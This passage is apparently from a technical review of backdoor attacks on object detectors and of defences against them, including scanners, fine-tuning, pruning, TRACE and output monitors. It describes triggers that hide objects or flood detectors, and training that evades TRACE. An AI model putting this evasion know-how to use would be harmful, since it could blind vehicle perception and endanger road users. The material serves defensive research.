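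Hiding an object is harder than giving it a wrong label partly because the trigger must suppress every candidate box, while changing one box is enough to produce a wrong label. Suppose a detector proposes 12 boxes on a stop sign, and the trigger has an independent 20% chance of changing each one. The chance that at least one box gets the wrong label is 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%, while the chance that all 12 change is about 4 in a billion. Even if the trigger had a 95% chance of suppressing each box, all 12 would disappear only 54% of the time. Real boxes on the same object aren't independent, so the actual difference is smaller.

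Qian and colleagues give two other reasons why detectors are harder to attack. Detectors have to locate objects as well as classify them, and their backdoors have to connect one trigger with several objects. The first reason matters if the attacker wants a false box in a particular place, but much less if the attacker wants the detector to miss an object, because then there is no box to place.

A trigger also usually takes up much more of a classifier's input than of a detector's. In the face experiments, the input was 224 pixels wide. If that width covers 20 centimetres at the face, sunglasses 14 centimetres wide span 157 pixels. On COCO, Dunnett and colleagues used triggers between 4 and 24 pixels wide.

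For the video test with the bandana, Wenger and colleagues first used a face-detection program to crop the faces from each frame. Such a program can enlarge a distant face to fill the classifier's input, though the image gets blurrier. A distant road sign can't be enlarged this way for an object detector, because the detector has to find the sign first.

### Why a classifier can't report a flood

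Overload has no counterpart in a classifier's output. An ordinary classifier trained to recognize ten people makes the same calculations for every picture and returns one name. A trigger can make that name wrong, but it can't make the classifier return 300 names. It also can't create extra work for non-maximum suppression, because classifiers don't use that step. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier backdoors in detectors mostly copied attacks on classifiers and overlooked weaknesses specific to detection, of which overload is the clearest example.

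The closest equivalent on image classifiers is an efficiency attack, which makes a classifier do more work than usual. It requires a classifier whose workload depends on the image. Some of these classifiers have several exits and stop at the first one where the network is confident enough in its answer. If 80% of images exit after a quarter of the calculations and the rest go through the whole network, the average image needs 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40% of the full work.

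A trigger that kept the confidence low at every early exit would make the classifier run all its layers, which takes 2.5 times the average work and 4 times the work for an easy image. The delay couldn't grow beyond that because there would be no more layers to run. By comparison, SPONGE made YOLOv5 about 22 times slower on a GPU. The delayed classifier could also still give the right answer.

Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attack on a classifier running on such a chip could increase energy use by making more of the values inside the network non-zero, but only up to the energy needed to perform every multiplication in the network.

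A backdoor in a detector can still create extra work for a classifier that processes the detector's output. If a face-recognition system runs its classifier once for each detected face, 200 false faces mean 200 extra runs.

### Blindness as a wrong label

Blindness to objects has a closer counterpart in image classifiers than floods of false detections do, because a classifier can have a label for "nothing here". For example, a classifier for wildlife cameras might label pictures without animals "empty". A backdoor could make it give that label to a picture of a deer, just as it could make it give any other wrong label.

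The final stage of the Faster R-CNN detector in *BadNets* could classify a region as "not a traffic sign", so a backdoor could hide a stop sign by making the detector assign the sign's region to that class.

The wildlife classifier has to make only one such mistake per picture, and it processes the deer and the trigger together. Under BLINDING, a detector has to make one for every object in view, including a pedestrian across the road from the ball, so blindness is more like many linked misclassifications than a single one.

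### Do pasted triggers carry over to the real world?

Doan and colleagues write that pasted triggers fail on real-world detectors but succeed in classification tasks. If this difference holds, a stranger who publishes a dataset with pasted triggers is much less of a threat to a detector than to a classifier.

For classifiers, the best support comes from another experiment by Wenger and colleagues. They photographed sunglasses and a bandana against a blank background, cut them out and pasted them onto images of clean faces. After training on these images, the networks responded to people wearing the real objects about as often as to faces with the objects pasted on. But the test covered only two triggers, both large and in the middle of the face, and the pasted versions were photographs of the same objects.

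*Just Rotate it* (2022) uses the angle of the sign itself as the trigger. The researchers trained a classifier on digitally rotated signs, then rotated a real stop sign and took 30 photographs at each angle. The success rate was similar to that on digital images. A camera changes the angle of a sign much less than the colours and outline of a small sticker, so this trigger transfers unusually easily from digital images to real signs.

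Other results are less favourable. Wenger and colleagues describe the results of an earlier test with glasses and sunglasses as mixed. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) argue in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* that even a classifier can't rely on memorizing a fixed pattern, because a camera never records a real object exactly the same way twice. So the problem Doan and colleagues found in detectors also exists in classifiers, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

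Dunnett and colleagues got wrong labels in their tests with real Post-it notes, which shows that the claim about detectors is too broad. A fair comparison with classifiers counts only the signs for which the detector no longer reported the correct class. The table gives the percentage of such signs, calculated from the group's results for ordinary poisoned data with a pasted square.

| Detector | Pasted trigger | Real Post-it note |
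|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 66 | 19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 14 | 1 |
| DINO | 94 | 78 |
| YOLOv5 | 97 | 78 |

The attack carried over from the pasted trigger to the real note fairly well on DINO and YOLOv5 but badly on FCOS. On Faster R-CNN it hardly worked even with the pasted trigger, so the real note can't explain the failure there. These results differ too much to treat detectors as a single category.

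How the attacker pastes the trigger also matters. Qian and colleagues attribute low real-world success rates mainly to a fixed trigger size, so they scale the trigger instead.

Distance is probably the biggest difference between the two sets of studies. The face photographs were close-ups, while Doan and colleagues filmed signs from up to 60 metres away. The attack on a classifier might also fail if the sunglasses were only 4 pixels wide, and the attack on a detector might work much better if the trigger covered half the sign.

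None of these studies separated the effect of the model type from the effect of the trigger's size. Researchers could do so by cropping the signs out of the dashboard videos and giving them to a classifier trained with the same pasted square. If the classifier recognized the trigger on distant signs and the detector did not, the difference would come from detection itself. If both failed at the same distance, the trigger's small size would be the more likely cause.

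## Tests of defences

A buyer can search a detector for a backdoor before installing it, try to repair it without knowing whether it has one, or monitor it while it runs. Searching and repairing require access to the network's parameters, which a customer who rents detection as an online service doesn't have. Monitoring requires only the detector's inputs and outputs. Most published tests of these defences cover backdoors that affect one object at a time, and very few cover overload.

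### Searching a model for its trigger

A scanner for backdoored models tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model alone. According to Zhao and colleagues, it adds a random pattern to clean images and adjusts the pattern until the detector makes the suspected error. If a very small pattern is enough, the scanner flags the model, because a clean detector should need a larger one.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, found that earlier scanners wrongly assume the trigger affects every instance equally. Suppose a detector proposes 12 boxes on a stop sign and a nearly correct pattern changes only three of them. If the scanner's loss is 3.0 for an unchanged box and 0.1 for a changed one, the average falls only to 2.3, and the scanner may discard the pattern. Django gives more weight to the boxes that respond most. If the three changed boxes had 90% of the weight, the loss would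 fall to 0.39.

Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models, covering three datasets, three detector designs and two types of attack. Django was up to 38% more accurate than six other methods and used about a tenth as much computation.

A scanner's accuracy combines missed backdoors with false alarms, but a buyer needs to know the two rates separately. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 10 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, it flags 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

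ODSCAN, a scanner presented at a security conference in 2024, also synthesizes changes to objects that activate the backdoor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, point out that both scanners need training data as well as the network's parameters. A supplier who planted a backdoor is unlikely to hand over trustworthy training data.

Many of the models for testing scanners come from TrojAI, a US government research programme that publishes collections of clean and backdoored networks. Of its first 13 rounds, only the tenth and the thirteenth concerned object detectors. Django's evaluation used models from the training sets of those two rounds. A test on models the scanner's developers had never seen would be stronger evidence, because they could not have tuned its settings to those models.

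### Can such a search find a failure of the whole image?

Django and ODSCAN both predate *Detector Collapse*, so their tests provide no direct evidence about overload or blindness. A search for a target class would probably miss BLINDING, because its trigger doesn't raise the score of any class.

A scanner could instead search for failures that affect the whole image. To look for blindness, it could adjust the pattern until it lowers the highest score anywhere in the image. To look for overload, it could raise the scores of candidates below the confidence threshold, as the Phantom Sponges attack does. Each would take one search, whereas trying every pair of true and false classes on COCO would take 80 × 79 = 6,320, so looking for whole-image failures might take less computation than looking for wrong labels.

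Interpreting what the search finds is harder. Phantom Sponges also floods clean detectors with false detections, so finding a pattern that does this doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The pattern would have to be much smaller or weaker than the ones that flood clean detectors of the same design, so the scanner needs measurements from those detectors too. A natural trigger adds another problem, because the search produces a flat pattern, while the detector may have learned to respond to balls seen from many sides.

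A simpler test might work better against natural triggers. A buyer could paste photographs of 1,000 everyday objects into 100 street scenes each and count the detections. A clean YOLOv5 takes 6.3 milliseconds per image on an RTX 3090, so the 100,000 images would take about ten and a half minutes. An object that wiped out the detections or added many false ones in scene after scene would stand out, wherever it was pasted. This is only an inference from how the attacks work, and the test would miss any trigger that isn't among the 1,000 objects.

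The defence that Wang and colleagues tested on their 72 SPONGE and 72 BLINDING models covers both failures. Both attacks act before NMS, and the defence checks for a shift in the distribution of predictions at that stage. Wang and colleagues kept only the most successful backdoors, so the tests leave out weaker ones, which are presumably harder to detect.

### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

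Fine-tuning continues the training on clean images in the hope that the network forgets the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tried this on YOLOv5 with COCO, using 10% of the clean test images and the original learning rate. The mAP on triggered images stayed below 13.

Their description doesn't specify whether this was SPONGE or BLINDING. A recovery to 13 would restore 36% of the accuracy lost to SPONGE, but only 19% of that lost to BLINDING. Either way, the detector would still be useless when the trigger was in view.

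The defence fails because clean images don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't penalize the network's response to it. Training changes that response only as a side effect of other changes, and a backdoor that hardly interferes with normal detection will also be hard to alter by training on normal detection.

A natural trigger, such as a basketball, could be an exception. If the buyer's images happened to include correctly labelled scenes with basketballs, fine-tuning would train the detector directly against the backdoor. Nobody appears to have reported such a test, and if the trigger were a rare object, the buyer's images would be unlikely to include it by chance.

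Dunnett and colleagues tested fine-tuning against local attacks, with far fewer images. They took detectors trained on Mapillary traffic signs and fine-tuned them on 50 or 100 clean images, repeating each run ten times with a different selection. They also tried FT-SAM, a variant that moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. The aim is to find parameters that still work after small changes, which tends to move them further from the attacker's values.

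Before fine-tuning, backdoors trained with the BadDet+ penalty hid 93% to 98% of signs that had the trigger in a fixed place. Afterwards, they still hid more than 40% in most cases, regardless of the version of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 50 images therefore weakened the backdoors substantially, but a detector that misses four in ten stop signs with the trigger is still unacceptable. Backdoors that relabel signs also survived. Those planted by poisoned data alone generally survived better than those planted with the penalty, and only one combination, poisoned data on FCOS followed by FT-SAM, stopped being a serious threat.

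Pruning removes neurons instead of retraining them. Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons of a backdoored YOLOv5 by their average activity on clean images and removed the least active first, on the theory that a backdoor relies on neurons that normal images don't activate. Accuracy on triggered images didn't recover, no matter how many neurons they removed. They concluded that the same neurons serve both the backdoor and normal detection. But in the *BadNets* sign detector, some neurons responded only to the trigger, so pruning might have worked there.

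In *Towards Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Liang (2024) propose a repair that uses inconsistencies between the modules of a two-stage detector to identify and remove the backdoor. For example, the region proposal network might still mark a pedestrian as an object while the second stage classifies the same region as background. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the method needs only clean data but doesn't work on other detector designs. In January 2026, they knew of no repair made for object detectors in general.

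This seems unlikely to work on *Detector Collapse*. SPONGE raises both objectness and class scores, and BLINDING lowers both, so the two stages may make the same error. A backdoor that affects only one stage should be easier to detect this way.

### Checking each image for a trigger

If the backdoor stays in the model, the user can still try to recognize images that contain a trigger. TRACE, a method by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, runs the detector on many altered copies of an image and measures how much the output changes. It needs no access to the model's parameters. Several of its developers also worked on *Detector Collapse*.

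One of its two checks looks for false objects. It blends 30 unrelated backgrounds into the image, in the main example at an opacity of 15%, and records each object's score in each blend. An ordinary object's score varies because it depends partly on the surroundings. A detector trained to label a certain patch a "person" does so on any background, so the score stays nearly constant. If a real car scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 on five backgrounds, the variance is 0.02. A false person that scores between 0.94 and 0.96 each time has a variance hundreds of times smaller.

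Stop signs cause false alarms in TRACE because they look alike everywhere and detectors recognize them on almost any background. TRACE therefore compares each object whose detection is suspiciously steady with a reference picture of its class, and ignores the object if the two are similar enough. The supplement to the TRACE paper shows 80 reference pictures for COCO, one per class, taken from the internet.

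TRACE's other check looks for missing objects by pasting a picture of a stop sign at random positions over 50 rounds. In a clean image, the detector finds the sign almost everywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, the sign's score drops sharply, but it recovers when the sign covers the trigger. TRACE also notes any objects that appear then, because the trigger was probably hiding them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested 42 backdoored models. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered images that are caught. A perfect method scores 1. The table gives the results on COCO.

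| Attack | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINDING | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.838 |
| Deleted labels | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.839 |
| Zero-size boxes | 0.837 | 0.869 | 0.788 |
| Generate an object | 0.937 | 0.757 | 0.801 |
| Two ordinary objects together as the trigger | 0.798 | 0.747 | 0.720 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that flags every image would score 0.67 if half the test images contained a trigger. The bottom row is therefore a modest result, and the older method Detector Cleanse, which averaged between 0.66 and 0.67 on COCO, did no better than flagging everything.

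The defence detects BLINDING well, however. A triggered image got a higher alarm score than a clean one in about 97% of random pairs on YOLOv5 and 94% on Faster R-CNN. A likely reason is that covering a single trigger brings back every object in the scene, a much larger change than the return of one pedestrian.

The paper doesn't give the share of clean images that TRACE flags at a fixed setting. If half the images contain a trigger and the errors are evenly split between false alarms and missed triggers, an F1 score of 0.934 means TRACE flags 6.6% of the clean images. A camera at 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames an hour, so checking them all would produce about 7,100 false alarms.

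TRACE is too slow to check every frame. Its 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds require 80 extra runs of the detector. YOLOv5 would need about half a second to do these one after another on an RTX 3090, but a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Under SPONGE, a single check would take 11 seconds. TRACE is therefore better suited to spot checks or to an investigation after an accident.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not test SPONGE. It is hard to guess how TRACE would respond, because false boxes on the road and the hedge might change with every new background and so look like ordinary objects. All the tests also used attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. A real ball close to the camera could be larger than the pasted stop sign, so the sign would never cover it completely.

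### Attackers who prepare for the check

An attacker who controls training can train the backdoor to evade a known defence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues simulated this for an object-hiding attack by adding a loss term that makes triggered images behave like clean ones in both of TRACE's checks. They varied the term's weight and measured how often the attack succeeded and how well TRACE could still distinguish triggered images from clean ones. In the table, separation is the share of random pairs of one triggered and one clean image in which the triggered image got the higher alarm score, so 50% is no better than guessing.

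| Weight of the added term | Attack succeeds | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 89% | 85% |
| 0.00005 | 84% | 79% |
| 0.0001 | 75% | 58% |
| 0.0005 | 58% | 59% |

They regard the falling success rate as proof that TRACE resists such attackers. The third row suggests otherwise, because by giving up 14 percentage points of success the attacker reduces TRACE almost to guessing. An attacker who can use the trigger again later may well accept the lower success rate. They did not run the same test with BLINDING.

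Other attacks evade the checks without special training. Detector Cleanse, which Chan and colleagues proposed alongside their attacks, blends features from clean objects into each detected box and measures the entropy of the class probabilities. It treats unusually low entropy as a sign of a wrong label and unusually high entropy as a sign of a disappearing object. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 30 images of a person under an umbrella. It flagged 5 when the backdoor relabelled the person and 1 when the backdoor hid the person. They suggest that the added features disturb the arrangement that serves as the trigger, so the backdoor switches off during the check.

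They also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a prediction, and found no suspicious spot. They argue that Django would also fail against the umbrella because it searches for a small fixed pattern, but they did not test this.

Cleaning every image instead of checking it does little against a robust trigger. When Dunnett and colleagues compressed images as JPEGs, no setting substantially weakened their backdoors without harming normal detection. At a quality setting of 25, which removes a lot of detail, the attack that relabels objects still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

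### Watching the detector's output

SPONGE and BLINDING cause such large failures that a monitor may be able to detect them by checking whether the detector is behaving normally, without identifying the trigger. The proposals below are based on how the failures work, not on measured detection rates.

A monitor can watch for overload by counting boxes and timing each frame. SPONGE delays YOLOv5 so much, even on a GPU, that an alarm set at 33 milliseconds would sound on the first affected frame. Frames also run late for ordinary reasons, such as another program using the processor. If that happens to one frame in 1,000, the alarm sounds 108 times an hour. Requiring three late frames in a row would reduce this to about once a year if the delays were independent. Delays usually cluster, so the true rate would be higher, but waiting a few frames should still remove most false alarms.

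The count should include the candidates before NMS, because the final list of detections can look normal during a flood, as in the attack on event cameras by Baek and colleagues. It would still miss small floods. In the TrackFlood tests, YOLO26 went from 6 detections per frame to 9, and the same increase happens when a car turns into a busier street.

Blindness doesn't change the timing, so the monitor needs a record of which objects should be there. A tracker provides one for objects already detected. Suppose it is following five objects, and the detector independently misses each one in 10% of frames. All five would then vanish at once in one frame out of 100,000, or about once an hour, and almost never for several frames in a row. Glare or a dirty lens can also hide every object at once, but a driver would want a warning about those too.

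This alarm doesn't work on an empty road, where there are no detections to lose. A variation on TRACE might help there. The software could occasionally paste a small picture of a stop sign into a copy of a frame and run the detector on it. A detector under BLINDING would probably miss the sign, and the test would need only one extra run. The picture and its position would have to vary, because an attacker who knew about the test could otherwise train the detector to report that sign in that position.

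Local disappearance leaves the rest of the list looking normal, so the monitor needs another source, such as radar or a second detector.

A second detector is useful even if it was trained on the same poisoned data, as long as its design is different. In the COCO tests by Dunnett and colleagues, deleting labels hid 97% of triggered objects from DINO but only 40% from Faster R-CNN, so running both would detect at least 60% of the objects. The BadDet+ penalty hid more than 95% from both, but an attacker using it would have to control both training runs.

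Comparing two detectors requires a second set of calculations and produces many harmless disagreements. Two clean detectors often disagree about a distant bicycle, so the monitor would have to act only on disagreements that last or that involve large objects nearby. It also can't identify which detector is right. An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can then respond safely, such as by slowing down and relying on its other sensors.

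### Which defence has been tried on which failure

In the table, "untested" means that none of the measurements described above covers the combination. "Failed" means that the attack remained a serious threat.

| Defence | Overload | Blindness | Local disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search (Django, ODSCAN) | untested | untested | tested in part, on older attacks |
| Predictions before NMS (Wang and colleagues) | tested on 72 models | tested on 72 models | untested |
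| Fine-tuning on clean images | failed, if the test used SPONGE | failed, if the test used BLINDING | failed in most cases |
| Pruning | failed, if the test used SPONGE | failed, if the test used BLINDING | untested |
| Repair for two-stage detectors | untested | untested | untested |
| JPEG compression | untested | untested | failed |
| Detector Cleanse | untested | tested, weak | failed |
| TRACE | untested | tested, good with pasted triggers | tested, moderate; failed against a prepared attacker |
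| Alarm on box count | untested, promising | untested, promising in busy scenes | untested, unlikely to work |
| Alarm on frame time | untested, promising | untested, unlikely to work | untested, unlikely to work |
| Comparison with tracking | untested | untested, promising for objects already seen | untested, limited |
| Comparison with radar or a second detector | untested | untested, promising | untested, promising |
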